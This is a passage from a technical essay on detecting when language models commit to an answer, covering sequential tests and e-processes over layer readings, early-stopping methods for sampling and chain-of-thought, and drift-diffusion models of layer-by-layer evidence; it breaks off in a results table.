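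Each lens reading is already a running total, because each layer adds to the residual stream and the lens reads the sum so far. The most tempting mistake is to add these readings together. Suppose the log-odds for B over C are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 at three successive layers. If we added these as separate observations, we would get 3.0, which is above the bound of 2.94, and conclude that the model had chosen B. But the log-odds at the third layer are only 1.5, a probability of about 82%. The sum of 3.0 counts the first layer's contribution three times and the second layer's twice.

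Adding up only the changes between layers avoids this. Starting from zero, the changes here are 0.5 each time, and their sum is 1.5, which is simply the latest reading. So a researcher can skip the addition and compare the latest reading with the bound. (The changes don't exactly match what each layer contributed, since the lens rescales the vector before scoring it. A layer that adds something unrelated to the question can therefore still alter the log-odds.)

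Under the plain threshold rule, a threshold of 2.94 gives a 5% error rate only if the readings are calibrated, meaning that the model goes on to answer B in 95% of the cases where the lens gives B a 95% probability. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens is biased, so its readings are unlikely to be calibrated without further correction.

### Dependence, deadlines and determinism

We still double count evidence if we replace raw readings with likelihood ratios but estimate those ratios separately for each layer. When layer 21 barely changes the state, its reading mostly repeats the one from layer 20, so adding both ratios counts the same evidence twice.

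The limits on the test's error rates still hold when observations are dependent, provided that the ratio is for the whole sequence and not a product of separate ratios. Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020) note in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* that Wald assumed independence only to make the ratio easy to calculate and to ensure that the test eventually ends. The efficiency result is weaker. For dependent data and more than two classes, *Toward Asymptotic Optimality* (2023) describes the test as only asymptotically optimal, meaning that its performance approaches the best possible as the number of observations grows. The version for several classes would suit a question with four options, since it stops only when one answer has a sufficient lead over each of the others.

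A model with 36 layers provides at most 36 observations, many of them nearly identical. With this limit, fixed bounds are no longer the best choice. *CC-AOS* (2026) explains that the value of another observation depends on how much time remains, so the bounds should change from stage to stage. The standard solution works backwards from the last stage, calculating how strong the evidence must be at each stage to justify stopping. In a language model, waiting until the last layer also removes all doubt about which answer the model prefers, because the reading there is the model's real output. Deciding earlier is useful only if it saves computation or gives someone time to act.

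The evidence may also arrive all at once, as it seemed to in Qwen3-4B at layer 25. The approximate formulas for error rates and stopping times assume that a single observation contributes very little compared with the bound, as Teng and Ertin explain. A test on Qwen might go through 24 uninformative layers and then overshoot the bound in a single step. It would find the same layer as a simple rule that picks the largest jump, and would gain nothing from its efficiency at combining many small pieces of evidence.

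Finally, chance plays a different role here than in Wald's factory, where another sample from the same batch could come out differently. A language model produces the same readings every time it processes the same prompt, apart from tiny numerical differences. A 5% error rate therefore describes only a population of questions, not the chance that a particular question would turn out differently. We can infer little from it about questions that are unlike the held-out ones.

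### Learning the ratio or calibrating the threshold

Ebihara and colleagues designed a method called SPRT-TANDEM to handle dependent sequences. They train a neural network to estimate the likelihood ratio from labelled examples, assuming that each observation depends directly on no more than a fixed number of earlier ones. If that number is one, and the two hypotheses are equally probable at the start, the total after three observations is

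$$S_3 = \lambda(x_1, x_2) + \lambda(x_2, x_3) - \lambda(x_2)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the log-odds of $H_1$ over $H_0$ given only the observations in brackets. Both pairs contain $x_2$, so the last term subtracts the evidence they share. If the readings of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 are calibrated and each includes everything in the one before, the first pair gives 1.0, the second pair gives 1.5, and the middle reading alone gives 1.0. The total is $1.0 + 1.5 - 1.0 = 1.5$, which is correct.

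The researchers tested SPRT-TANDEM on three sets of videos, where it was more accurate than other early classifiers and used fewer frames. To adapt it to language models, one could replace the frames with layer readings and use the model's final answer as the label. The estimates would need to be very accurate, because errors in the ratio accumulate along the sequence. If the estimated contribution of each layer were 0.1 too high, the total after 30 layers would be 3 too high, which is as large as the bound.

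A simpler option is to calibrate the threshold directly, without likelihoods. A researcher would run the complete stopping rule on held-out questions at several thresholds and keep the lowest one at which no more than 5% of the early answers differed from the final ones. The test has to cover the complete rule rather than each layer separately, because a rule that stops at the first crossing can go wrong at any layer. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a related approach. It stops the full computation once the entropy of the lens's prediction, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, falls below a threshold. It checks the entropy only every few layers, using the interval that saves the most time on validation data while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit.

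Calibration does not assume that layers are independent, but it does need enough data. Even if a rule makes no mistakes on the held-out questions, we need at least 59 questions to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%. A calibrated threshold may also stop working when the questions or the model change.

### Repeated checks and e-processes

Every extra check of a model's state is another opportunity for a false alarm. If one check has a false-alarm rate of 1%, then 100 independent checks have a probability of

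$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

of producing at least one. Successive readings from a model are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but we would have to measure it to know by how much. This is a particular concern for a safety monitor that runs continuously. Dividing the allowed error rate by the number of checks solves the problem, but each check then becomes much less sensitive, and someone has to decide on the number of checks in advance.

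An e-process makes it safe to check as often as one likes. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets against a null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair or worse for the gambler if the hypothesis were true. The gambler can change the size of the bets but can never go into debt. Under the null hypothesis, the gambler cannot expect to make money, however cleverly they choose when to stop. If $E_t$ is the gambler's wealth at time $t$, an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the chance of ever becoming rich:

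$$P\left(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha$$

So if we reject the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches $100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how many times we look.

The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is one example of an e-process. Each observation multiplies it by $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$, and if $H_0$ is true, this multiplier averages exactly 1. The observations can depend on each other as long as the average multiplier under $H_0$, given everything observed so far, is never above 1. This condition could easily fail for lens readings, because a biased lens drifts in a predictable direction, and the ratio could grow from the drift alone, without any evidence about the answer.

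Jazbec, Forré and colleagues (2023), in *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets*, came closest to a sequential test over layers. Their networks had trained output stages, or exits, at several depths, so that computation could stop early. With standard methods, a label ruled out at one exit could reappear as plausible at a later one. To prevent this, the researchers kept a running product of ratios for each label and removed the label permanently once its product passed $1/\alpha$.

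The network is deterministic and sees only one input, so there is no stream of random observations to bet on. They therefore treated the weights of the output stages as random. An exact guarantee would require knowing the correct label, so they used an approximation, and the guarantee weakens as the approximation gets worse. On unfamiliar inputs, the set of plausible answers tended to become empty. Just before that, it could be very small, which a user might mistake for high confidence.

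### Sequential tests already in use

Sequential tests on language models have so far mostly used other kinds of evidence. *CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) and *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) present methods for determining how many times to ask a model the same question. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) presents CES, which determines when to end a chain of thought. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents Sequential-EDFL, which ends a response once its text contains enough information. Each method has a stated error rate, but none of these is the rate of wrong answers.

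| Method | Unit of evidence | Reported saving | Error that the stated rate refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConSol | One complete answer | 64–89% fewer tokens than a vote over 40 answers | Declaring a leading answer when the top two are equally likely |
| CITE | One complete answer | About 12 answers per question on one medical benchmark | Certifying a pre-chosen answer that is not the single most common one |
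| CES | One paragraph of reasoning | 20% fewer tokens, with accuracy 3.6 points lower | Stopping when the signal has no upward trend |
| Sequential-EDFL | One token | 22–28% fewer tokens than other stopping rules | Stopping before enough information has accumulated |

**ConSol** asks a language model the same question repeatedly until the leading answer is sufficiently far ahead of the runner-up. Taking the most common of many answers often improves results on hard problems. Separate runs are independent, so they fit Wald's assumptions much better than layers do. Compared with a vote over 40 answers, ConSol's accuracy ranged from 1.5 percentage points lower on graduate-level science questions to 10 points higher on one set of competition problems.

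However, ConSol's settings leave little of the original statistical guarantee. It tests whether the leader receives 50% or 50.01% of the votes for the top two answers, and it sets $\beta$ to about 0.95. Each vote then changes the running total by only 0.0002, and the upper threshold is 0.00048, so the test stops as soon as the leader is three votes ahead. If two answers were equally likely, one of them would almost certainly gain a three-vote lead at some point, so the actual error rate could be far above the nominal 5%. According to Fischer and Ramdas, Wald's thresholds guarantee only that this error rate is at most $\alpha/(1-\beta)$, which is almost 100% with ConSol's settings. The three-vote rule may still be sensible, since most questions in these benchmarks had a clear leader.

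**CITE.** The guarantee for CITE is much stronger. The user names a target answer before seeing any votes, and an e-process bets that it is more common than its closest rival. With a bet of half the current wealth, each vote for the target multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each vote for the rival multiplies it by 0.5. After 12 votes to 1, the wealth would be about 65. For an overall error rate of 5%, the threshold is 60 and not 20, because CITE divides the 5% between three possible failures. One of them is that a more common answer exists but has not appeared yet. (The full method averages over several bet sizes.)

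On a set of emergency-room cases, CITE certified the target at least 98% of the time for Qwen3-30B, after an average of about 12 answers. A test with a fixed number of answers certified it 11% of the time, with 256 answers or more. When Ota and colleagues deliberately chose the runner-up as the target, no method falsely certified it more than 5.2% of the time in any setting, which is consistent with the 5% limit. The guarantee does not apply if the user chooses the target after seeing which answer is leading. If a model usually makes the same mistake, CITE will certify that mistake as the model's most common answer.

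**CES.** After each paragraph of reasoning, CES forces an answer and counts how many consecutive forced answers have agreed, up to a maximum of eight. An e-process bets that this signal will be higher than its own slow-moving average. When the e-process's wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, the model stops and returns its current answer. A second e-process can give up on a question if the signal keeps falling. The researchers tested three models on four sets of mathematics problems. With the full token budget, average accuracy was 72.6%. With only the first e-process, it was 69.0% using 80% of the tokens and 56.7% using half. The best rival method, which used 50 held-out examples to calibrate its threshold, reached 68.3% and 54.5% respectively.

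If the signal does not tend to rise above its average, the chance that CES ever stops early is at most $\alpha$. But a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer also produces a rising signal, and stopping it does not count as a false alarm. This is a realistic danger, given how much accuracy Vitenko's small Qwen3 model lost when it had to return an answer after four consecutive forced answers agreed.

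CES can also miss a preference that is strong from the start, because it responds to increases in the signal rather than to its level. When the researchers used the model's confidence as the signal, the confidence often levelled off near its maximum, so the wealth hardly grew. For the same reason, an e-process of this kind would probably never stop R1 on the "New World Order" question, where the probe's confidence was above 90% from the start.

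Short sequences also cause difficulties. One standard betting rule, designed for long series, reduced its bets to zero within the first few paragraphs and kept them there. Even with the largest bets that CES allows, wealth can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 per step, so reaching a threshold of 20 takes at least eight steps. A test run over the layers of a model would therefore detect a sudden jump late, and could miss one near the end.

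**Sequential-EDFL** compares the model with a deliberately weakened version of it, which might lack the documents or examples in the prompt. For each token, it computes the information lift, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two versions give that token. Each probability takes all the earlier tokens into account, so the logarithms can be added without double counting, unlike lens readings. However, the method replaces negative values with zero, which discards evidence in favour of the weaker version. The running total is then no longer a true log-likelihood ratio, and the method has to correct for the total's tendency to rise.

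The correction relies on estimates of the average lift and its variance, and the guarantee holds only if these are cautious enough. Shihab and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a target error rate of 10%. They counted a stop as premature if the answer at that point differed from the one the model would eventually have reached, or if the text broke off mid-sentence. With their default safety margins, 8.3% of stops were premature, compared with 12.4% without the margins. The theorem concerns the difference between the lift and its expected value at each token, which averages zero however informative the text is, so only the experiments provide evidence that a stop coincides with a settled answer.

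A model can also settle on a wrong answer. Across the benchmarks, between 13.2% and 22.7% of high-lift responses were incorrect. Adding a separate check of the answer before stopping reduced this share to 10.9%.

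## Modelling the path to an answer as drift and diffusion

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model (DDM), the continuous version of Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to explain which option people choose and how long they take. If a language model's log-odds followed the DDM from layer to layer, we could predict how many more layers it would need to settle on an answer to a harder question, instead of only measuring this afterwards.

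### Drift, noise and bounds

*Knowing When to Move* (2026) applies the DDM to people in traffic, such as a pedestrian who has to choose between crossing and waiting. A single total, $x(t)$, represents the evidence for crossing minus the evidence for waiting. It changes over time according to

$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW_t$$

The drift $v$ is the average rate at which the total moves towards one option. $W_t$ is a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk, and $s$ sets how much noise it adds. The pedestrian decides to cross if the total reaches the upper bound $a$, and to wait if it reaches the lower bound $-a$. The total starts at zero if the pedestrian has no initial preference, and nearer to one of the bounds otherwise.

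Reaching a bound takes only part of the measured response time. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* attributes the rest to perceiving the stimulus and carrying out the response. Researchers usually combine the times for these two steps into one parameter, the non-decision time.

*Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) notes that the DDM shares the efficiency of Wald's test, so it reaches a given accuracy in the shortest average time. The DDM also fits the behaviour of people and animals well. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) points out that people's response times have a long tail of slow responses. The DDM produces the same tail because a noisy path occasionally wanders between the bounds for a long time. It also explains why people make more mistakes when they hurry. In the model, hurrying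 corresponds to a lower bound, which leaves less time for the noise to average out.

The early model predicted that correct and wrong choices would take equally long, which experimenters rarely observed. In 1978, Roger Ratcliff solved this problem by letting the drift vary from trial to trial. Trials with a weak drift take longer and go wrong more often, so mistakes are slower on average than correct choices.

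Recordings of neurons in monkeys also match the model. In one type of experiment, monkeys moved their eyes left or right to report which way some of the dots on a screen were moving. Neurons in one visual area responded noisily to the motion. In a second area, which helps control eye movements, activity built up, and the monkey responded when that activity reached about the same level each time.

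The DDM has separate parameters for the strength of the evidence and the decision-maker's caution, so researchers can check whether each parameter changes when it should. In *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (2024), the estimated drift, which represents the strength of the evidence, fell as the task became harder, whether participants had to be fast or accurate.

### Accuracy and decision time

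Suppose that the drift points towards the correct answer and the path starts at zero. Slides from Princeton University give formulas for the error rate and the mean decision time, which amount to

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2va/s^2}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right)$$

The first formula comes from assuming that we know the size of the drift but not its direction. A total of $x$ then gives a log-likelihood ratio of $2vx/s^2$ in favour of the positive direction. At the bound the ratio is $2va/s^2$, which the formula converts into a probability. The second formula comes from the average endpoint of a path. A path ends at $+a$ if the choice is correct and at $-a$ if it is wrong, so the average endpoint is $a(2P-1)$, which equals $a\tanh(va/s^2)$. Dividing this by the average speed $v$ gives the average time.

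We can treat each layer of a language model as one unit of time. The table shows the results for a drift of 0.2 per layer, noise of 0.5 and bounds at ±1.5, and when some of these values change.

| Setting | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| $v = 0.2$, $s = 0.5$, $a = 1.5$ | 92% | 6.3 layers |
| Bound doubled to 3 | 99% | 14.8 layers |
| Drift halved to 0.1 | 77% | 8.1 layers |
| No drift | 50% | 9.0 layers |

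The last row shows a risk in using a bound to define commitment. Even with no evidence either way, noise carries the path to a bound after nine layers on average.

A bias in the starting point can also change the outcome. If the path starts a third of the way towards the correct answer, at 0.5, accuracy rises from 92% to 97%. If it starts equally far towards the wrong one, accuracy falls to 80%. A model that tends to choose the letter A might behave like this.

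The formulas assume a continuous path, but in a network the total changes one layer at a time, so it usually overshoots the bound, as in Wald's test. Correcting the first row for this overshoot gives a decision time of about 8 layers and an accuracy of about 95%.

*Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) places the bounds at 0 and $a$, so its $a$ is twice as large as the one used here. It also fixes the noise $s$ at 1, as researchers often do, because doubling $v$, $s$ and $a$ together leaves every prediction unchanged. Lens readings would not require fixing any of the three, because log-odds already have a scale.

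### Finding the parameters in a network

Each part of the DDM has a plausible equivalent across a model's layers, but none of them fits perfectly.

| Part of the DDM | Closest equivalent | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Total evidence | Log-odds between two answers | A biased lens can produce its own trend |
| Drift | Average change in log-odds per layer | Every layer has different weights |
| Noise | Irregular changes from layer to layer | The same input always gives the same path |
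| Bound | A threshold on the log-odds | The model does not stop there |
| Starting point | Log-odds before the first layer, or with the question removed | Early lens readings are unreliable |
| Non-decision time | Layers that read the question or convert a choice into a letter | These layers may overlap with the decision |

The bound is the biggest difficulty. A standard transformer runs all its layers however strong the evidence is. Bogacz and colleagues distinguish between free-response experiments, in which participants answer when they are ready, and interrogation, in which they have to answer at a set time. A forward pass is more like interrogation, where the best strategy is to ignore bounds and choose whichever answer is ahead at the end. After $T$ layers, the total has a mean of $vT$ and a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{T}$, so

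$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{v\sqrt{T}}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the original values of $v$ and $s$, matching the accuracy of 92% takes about 12 layers instead of 6.3. A model with 32 layers would reach 99%.

The analyst therefore has to impose the bound, and the path can turn back after crossing it. In the same example, the first crossing favours the wrong answer on 8% of questions, but only 1% of paths are still on the wrong side at layer 32. So on at least 7% of questions, the first crossing would mark a "commitment" to an answer that the model does not give. A bound could be real in a network that stops computing once it is confident, or in a chain of thought, where the model itself ends the reasoning.

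Noise is also hard to define, because the model is deterministic. The variation has to come from different prompts or, in a chain of thought, from sampling different texts. Differences between prompts have two sources. Some questions are easier for the model and have a higher drift at every layer, while irregular pushes at individual layers are closer to what the DDM calls noise. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) separates the two by drawing the drift for each trial from a normal distribution. If this distribution has a standard deviation of $s_v$ and we ignore the bounds, the variance across questions after $t$ layers is

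$$\mathrm{Var}[x(t)] = s^2 t + s_v^2 t^2$$

Noise adds variance in proportion to depth, and differences in drift add it in proportion to depth squared. A plot of variance against depth could therefore help distinguish them, but only if $v$ and $s$ don't change with depth. The meta-analysis *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists constant parameters, continuous accumulation and a single stage of processing among the DDM's central assumptions. Looped models reuse the same layers, so they fit the constant-parameter assumption better than standard transformers do. Multiple-choice questions may violate the single-stage assumption, since Wong and colleagues found signs that models first select an option and later look up its letter.

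### Final log-odds as a decision variable

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's final log-odds behave like the evidence in a noisy decision. They used a theory from neuroscience called statistical decision confidence. Suppose an experimenter controls the strength $\Delta$ of a stimulus, with positive values favouring answer A and negative values favouring B. The decision-maker has access only to a noisy version of it:

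$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon$$

The sign of $d$ determines the choice. Confidence is the probability that this choice is correct given $d$, and it increases as $d$ gets further from zero. Kumaran and colleagues could not observe $d$ in a language model, so they used the difference between the logits of the two answers instead.

They tested models that accept images. In one task, the model picked which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast. In others, it picked the larger of two circles or judged whether a shape was more angular or more round. Since the same image always produces the same logits, the researchers created many images with the same $\Delta$ but different irrelevant details, such as the exact pattern of the noise. They also included a text-only task, where the model chose the city with the larger population.

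If the log-odds track $d$, we should see four patterns, which the paper calls signatures:

1. The model chooses A more often as the stimulus favours A more strongly.
2. The average log-odds increase with $\Delta$.
3. Among stimuli of equal strength, answers with larger log-odds, in either direction, are more often correct.
4. As the stimulus gets stronger, the size of the log-odds increases for correct answers and decreases for wrong ones. On a graph, the two lines form what the researchers call a folded X.

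The fourth pattern is surprising: a stronger stimulus makes the model less confident when it is wrong. This happens because noise has to overcome the stimulus to produce a mistake, and when the stimulus is strong, the noise usually only just exceeds it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, raising $\Delta$ from 0.5 to 2 increases the average distance between $d$ and zero from 1.01 to 2.06 for correct choices, but reduces it from 0.64 to 0.37 for wrong ones.

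Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed all four patterns. In the contrast task, stimulus strength predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.864 (the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one). The size of the log-odds reached 0.907, and the two together reached 0.926. When the circles were equal, the model chose the lower one as larger only about 12.5% of the time. In a DDM, this strong tendency to choose the upper circle could reflect a biased starting point.

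The table gives some of the slopes for the fourth pattern. The last four rows come from CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes. The units differ between rows, so only the signs can be compared.

| Task | Model | Slope, correct answers | Slope, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Circle size | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Contrast | Gemini Flash 3 | +13.84 | −19.10 |
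| City population | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| City population | Gemma 3 12B | +0.68 | −0.59 |
| CLEVR, counting | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| CLEVR, counting | Gemini Flash 3 | +1.18 | −0.09 |
| CLEVR, existence | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1.22 | +0.02 |
| CLEVR, existence | Gemini Flash 3 | +0.62 | +0.14 |

In the simpler tasks, the only exception to the folded X was Gemma 3 on contrast, where the slope for wrong answers was flat. The researchers left out Gemma 4's results on circle size because the model was close to guessing. On the city task, Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time and the true population ratio predicted its individual choices poorly, but its log-odds still followed the third and fourth patterns.

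Kumaran and colleagues then showed Qwen its own answers to the contrast task and told it to abstain if it thought an answer had less than a 60% chance of being correct. It abstained on 87.7% of trials, and 99.95% of the answers it kept were correct, compared with 92.2% of all its answers. But 91.2% of the answers it withheld were also correct, so it was far more cautious than the prompt required. The researchers chose this wording because the model kept nearly every answer under more permissive prompts and nearly always abstained under stricter ones.

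Qwen's decisions about whether to abstain matched a simple rule, withholding the answers with the smallest log-odds, on 91.6% of trials, though two unrelated policies that both abstained 87.7% of the time would agree on 78%. The log-odds also predicted abstention better than stimulus strength did. This threshold resembles a decision bound because it applies to the log-odds, but it determined whether Qwen would release an answer it had already produced and had no influence on when the answer formed.

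The full pattern did not appear in CLEVR. In images with different amounts of blur, the models had to say whether two groups of objects were equal in number or whether a particular object was present. Larger log-odds still went with correct answers at a given level of blur, and adding them to the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072. But the slopes for wrong answers were flat or slightly positive. The paper describes them as never negative, although its table gives −0.089 for Gemini on counting. Kumaran and colleagues do not treat this as a clear failure. Blur makes a question harder without favouring either answer, so it provides no scale from "strongly A" to "strongly B", and the theory makes no definite prediction here.

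These experiments are good evidence that, in simple tasks, the final log-odds measure the strength of the evidence and don't just label the winning answer. They are not evidence of accumulation to a bound, because the researchers measured only the final logits. For Gemini, which writes out its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length and took a single reading there. The equation $d = \Delta + \varepsilon$ has no time variable. A model that added up noisy evidence over 32 layers would end with a total of $32v$ plus normally distributed noise, which is the same equation in different units, but a single layer that computed the answer at once could give the same result.

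The simplest DDM with a bound fits these results less well. Every decision in it ends with the total at the same distance from zero, so the final total could not be used to tell confident choices from doubtful ones. Fixed-depth processing without a bound would explain the third and fourth patterns more naturally.

### Evidence that arrives one letter at a time

If we control when each piece of evidence arrives, we can measure how much it contributes to the answer. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven language models a sequence of letters, one per conversation turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard version had 40 letters, about 22 of one and 18 of the other. A running total that adds 1 for one letter and subtracts 1 for the other solves this task perfectly. The researchers used regression to estimate how strongly the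 letter at each position influenced the final log-odds.

When the models had to answer immediately, the last few letters influenced the answer much more than the rest did. A decision bound would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because letters that arrive after the total has reached the bound would not affect the answer. The models also did worse on longer sequences, even though the difference between the two counts was larger. A process that added up evidence with independent noise would do better on longer sequences, since the difference grows faster than the noise.

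Letting the models reason before answering made the weights almost equal. The amount of reasoning depended much more on the number of letters than on how close the two counts were. In a DDM, a close contest should take longer, while extra letters should not matter once the total has reached a bound. In the examples the researchers examined, the models went back through the whole list, wrote down intermediate counts and sometimes rechecked them. This looks more like counting than like waiting until one letter is far enough ahead.

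Xue and colleagues caution that their weights describe how the input affects the answer, not what happens inside the model. They did not check whether the hidden states contained a running count. A model could keep an accurate count and still fail to use it when answering.

### Hidden states as drifting particles

Physicists describe the motion of a particle in a fluid with an equation that combines predictable drift and random disturbances. Two groups have applied the same kind of equation to a language model's entire hidden state. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (Sarfati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the layers of one forward pass as time. The researchers cut Thoreau's *Walden* into pieces of 50 tokens, ran thousands of them through a 24-layer version of GPT-2, and tracked the hidden state at the last token of each piece.

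The paths formed a fairly tight bundle. Keeping 256 of the 1,024 dimensions at each layer preserved most of the information about the next token. The researchers predicted where a state would be some layers later by applying the bundle's overall rotation and stretching to it. The prediction errors were close to normally distributed, and their variance doubled about every four layers. Simulated paths with this drift and noise looked much like the real ones. Several Llama and Mistral models gave similar results, although the last layer of the Mistral and Llama 3.2 models did not fit. A GPT-2 with random weights did not follow the equation.

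This is quite different from the DDM, in which noise adds the same variance at every step. A DDM's prediction errors also grow with the number of steps ahead being predicted, whereas Sarfati and colleagues found that the size of the error depended only on the layer they were predicting, not on the layer they started from. They emphasise that the real paths are deterministic and that their "noise" is the part that a linear prediction misses. Their equation also contains no candidate answers and no bound. To connect it to a decision, we would have to measure how far each state moves in the direction that favours one answer over another.

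In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) treated each sentence of a chain of thought as a time step. They recorded the last layer's state after each sentence in about 9,800 reasoning texts from eight models. Their description kept only forty dimensions, which captured about half of the variance. A single linear rule for predicting the next state explained 51% of the variance between sentences. The remaining errors fell into several clusters, which a single drift with ordinary noise would not produce.

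They therefore let the process switch between four regimes, each with its own drift and noise. This raised the explained variance to 68% according to the main text, or 74% according to a table comparing versions of the method. In that table, a single regime in the same 40 dimensions explained 58%. Switching seems to help, but the researchers had first removed small movements between sentences to make the paths cleaner. If answers develop through many small steps, removing those movements could have discarded some of the evidence.

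In another experiment, they inserted misinformation into the reasoning of two models and asked after each step whether a false claim was true. The probability of "true" tended to either stay near 0 or rise sharply towards 1. A switching model with three regimes predicted whether the probability would end up low or high with 88% accuracy for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B.

A steady change in evidence can produce a sharp rise in probability. Suppose the log-odds rise steadily from −10 to +10 over 50 steps. The probability stays below 12% for about the first 20 steps, climbs to 88% over the next ten, and stays above 88% for the last 20. Because a steady drift can look like a sudden switch on a probability plot, it is better to plot log-odds when testing for accumulation.

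### Telling gradual accumulation from a jump

Nobody seems to have published a direct fit of the drift-diffusion model (DDM) to layer-by-layer readouts. Hu and colleagues came closest by using the path of the log-odds to predict people's response times, but they did not estimate a drift, noise or bound for the language models. So it is still unclear whether evidence for an answer builds up over many layers or mostly arrives in a single jump.

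Averaging over questions can make sudden jumps look like steady drift. Suppose the log-odds on every question stay at 0 and then jump to 3, with the jumps spread evenly over ten layers. The average rises by 0.3 per layer. Individual paths would reveal the jumps, because halfway through, half the questions are at 0 and half are at 3, whereas with drift and noise most would be around 1.5. Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about the monkeys' neurons, whose activity rises smoothly on average but may change abruptly on individual trials.

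Rankings can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a gradual change in log-odds look sudden. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found their hard decision layer by ranking the options, and a tiny change in the logits can reorder options that are nearly tied.

The distribution of decision times is another test of the DDM, which predicts a single peak with a long tail of late decisions, although a network with few layers would cut the tail short. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a similar measure for a 12-layer model, using the tuned lens on 204,800 tokens to find the layer at which the correct next token first ranked top. The distribution had two peaks: 9.7% of tokens reached the top before or at the first layer, and 17.8% at the eighth to tenth layers. The six layers in between added only 1.2% to 4.0% each, compared with about 6% for each layer in the peaks. A single DDM would not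 produce this shape, but a mixture of easy and hard tokens might. For example, "Lincoln" after "Abraham" already ranked top after the first layer. About 8% of all tokens ranked top at some layer but not at the end, so reaching the top was not the same as crossing a bound that ends the process.

A more informative experiment would vary the strength of the evidence and measure the log-odds at every layer. The contrast images from Kumaran and colleagues would suit this, since their strength is known and there are many versions at each level. If evidence accumulates towards a fixed bound, the log-odds should cross it at a later layer for weaker images, and the model should make more mistakes on them. If one layer produces most of the change in the log-odds, weaker images should produce a smaller jump at the same layer. Curth and colleagues found that some larger models needed more layers for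 longer family stories, but a longer story requires more steps of reasoning, which is not the same as having weaker evidence.

Before interpreting fitted parameters, researchers would need to check that their method can recover known ones. They could simulate paths with a set drift, noise and bound, using the same number of layers as the real model, and see whether the fit returns those values. They should also fit simulated paths that contain only jumps. If the method gives a sensible drift and bound for those paths too, researchers can't use it to determine which process produced the real data.

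The last step is to fit both models to the same questions and compare their predictions on new ones. The DDM needs some restrictions for a fair test. If the drift can take any value at each layer, it can be zero everywhere except layer 25, which makes the DDM a jump model. One solution is to estimate the DDM's parameters from questions with strong evidence, then predict the paths for questions with weak evidence by changing only the drift, in proportion to the strength of the evidence. The jump model would have to predict these paths too, keeping the jump at the same layer and changing only its size.

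## Timing commitment by asking the model to answer early

A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, many more steps than a forward pass has layers. Finding when the model commits to an answer in that text doesn't require a lens, because the last layer gives the model's actual output probabilities at every token. But those probabilities are for the next token, which is usually part of the reasoning rather than an answer. Researchers therefore either calculate the probability of certain answer phrases at each token, or cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately.

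### Scoring fixed answers at every token

Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it fill in a five-line template. For the numbers 12, 7, 5 and 10, a correct response would be:

```
s1 = 12 + 7 = 19
s2 = 5 + 10 = 15
total = 19 + 15 = 34
parity = even
Verdict: yes
```

At every token before the verdict, they calculated the probability that the model would write the verdict line next, once with "yes" and once with "no". The log-odds at token $t$ is then

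$$\delta_t = \ln P(\text{Verdict: yes} \mid \text{text up to } t) - \ln P(\text{Verdict: no} \mid \text{text up to } t)$$

Halfway through the second line, the model is very unlikely to write either phrase, because the template requires something else there, but the log-odds can still be large.

The answer onset, $\tau_{\text{onset}}$, is the first token at which a simple program can read the verdict from the text. If $a^*$ is the eventual answer, the commitment time is

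$$\tau_{\text{commit}} = \min\{t < \tau_{\text{onset}} : |\delta_t| \ge 2 \text{ and } \delta_s \text{ favours } a^* \text{ for all } t \le s < \tau_{\text{onset}}\}$$

The margin of 2 applies only at the commitment time. The log-odds can shrink afterwards, as long as they don't change sign before the verdict. The lead is $\tau_{\text{onset}} - \tau_{\text{commit}}$.

The researchers also tried a reworded prompt, a version with "affirmative" and "negative" as the answers, and a different task, in which the model had to answer whether one sum was larger than another. They later repeated all four experiments with stricter control of the output format.

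| Task | Mean answer onset | Mean lead | Median lead | Mean lead, stricter format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | Token 43 | 17.4 | 10 | 3.5 |
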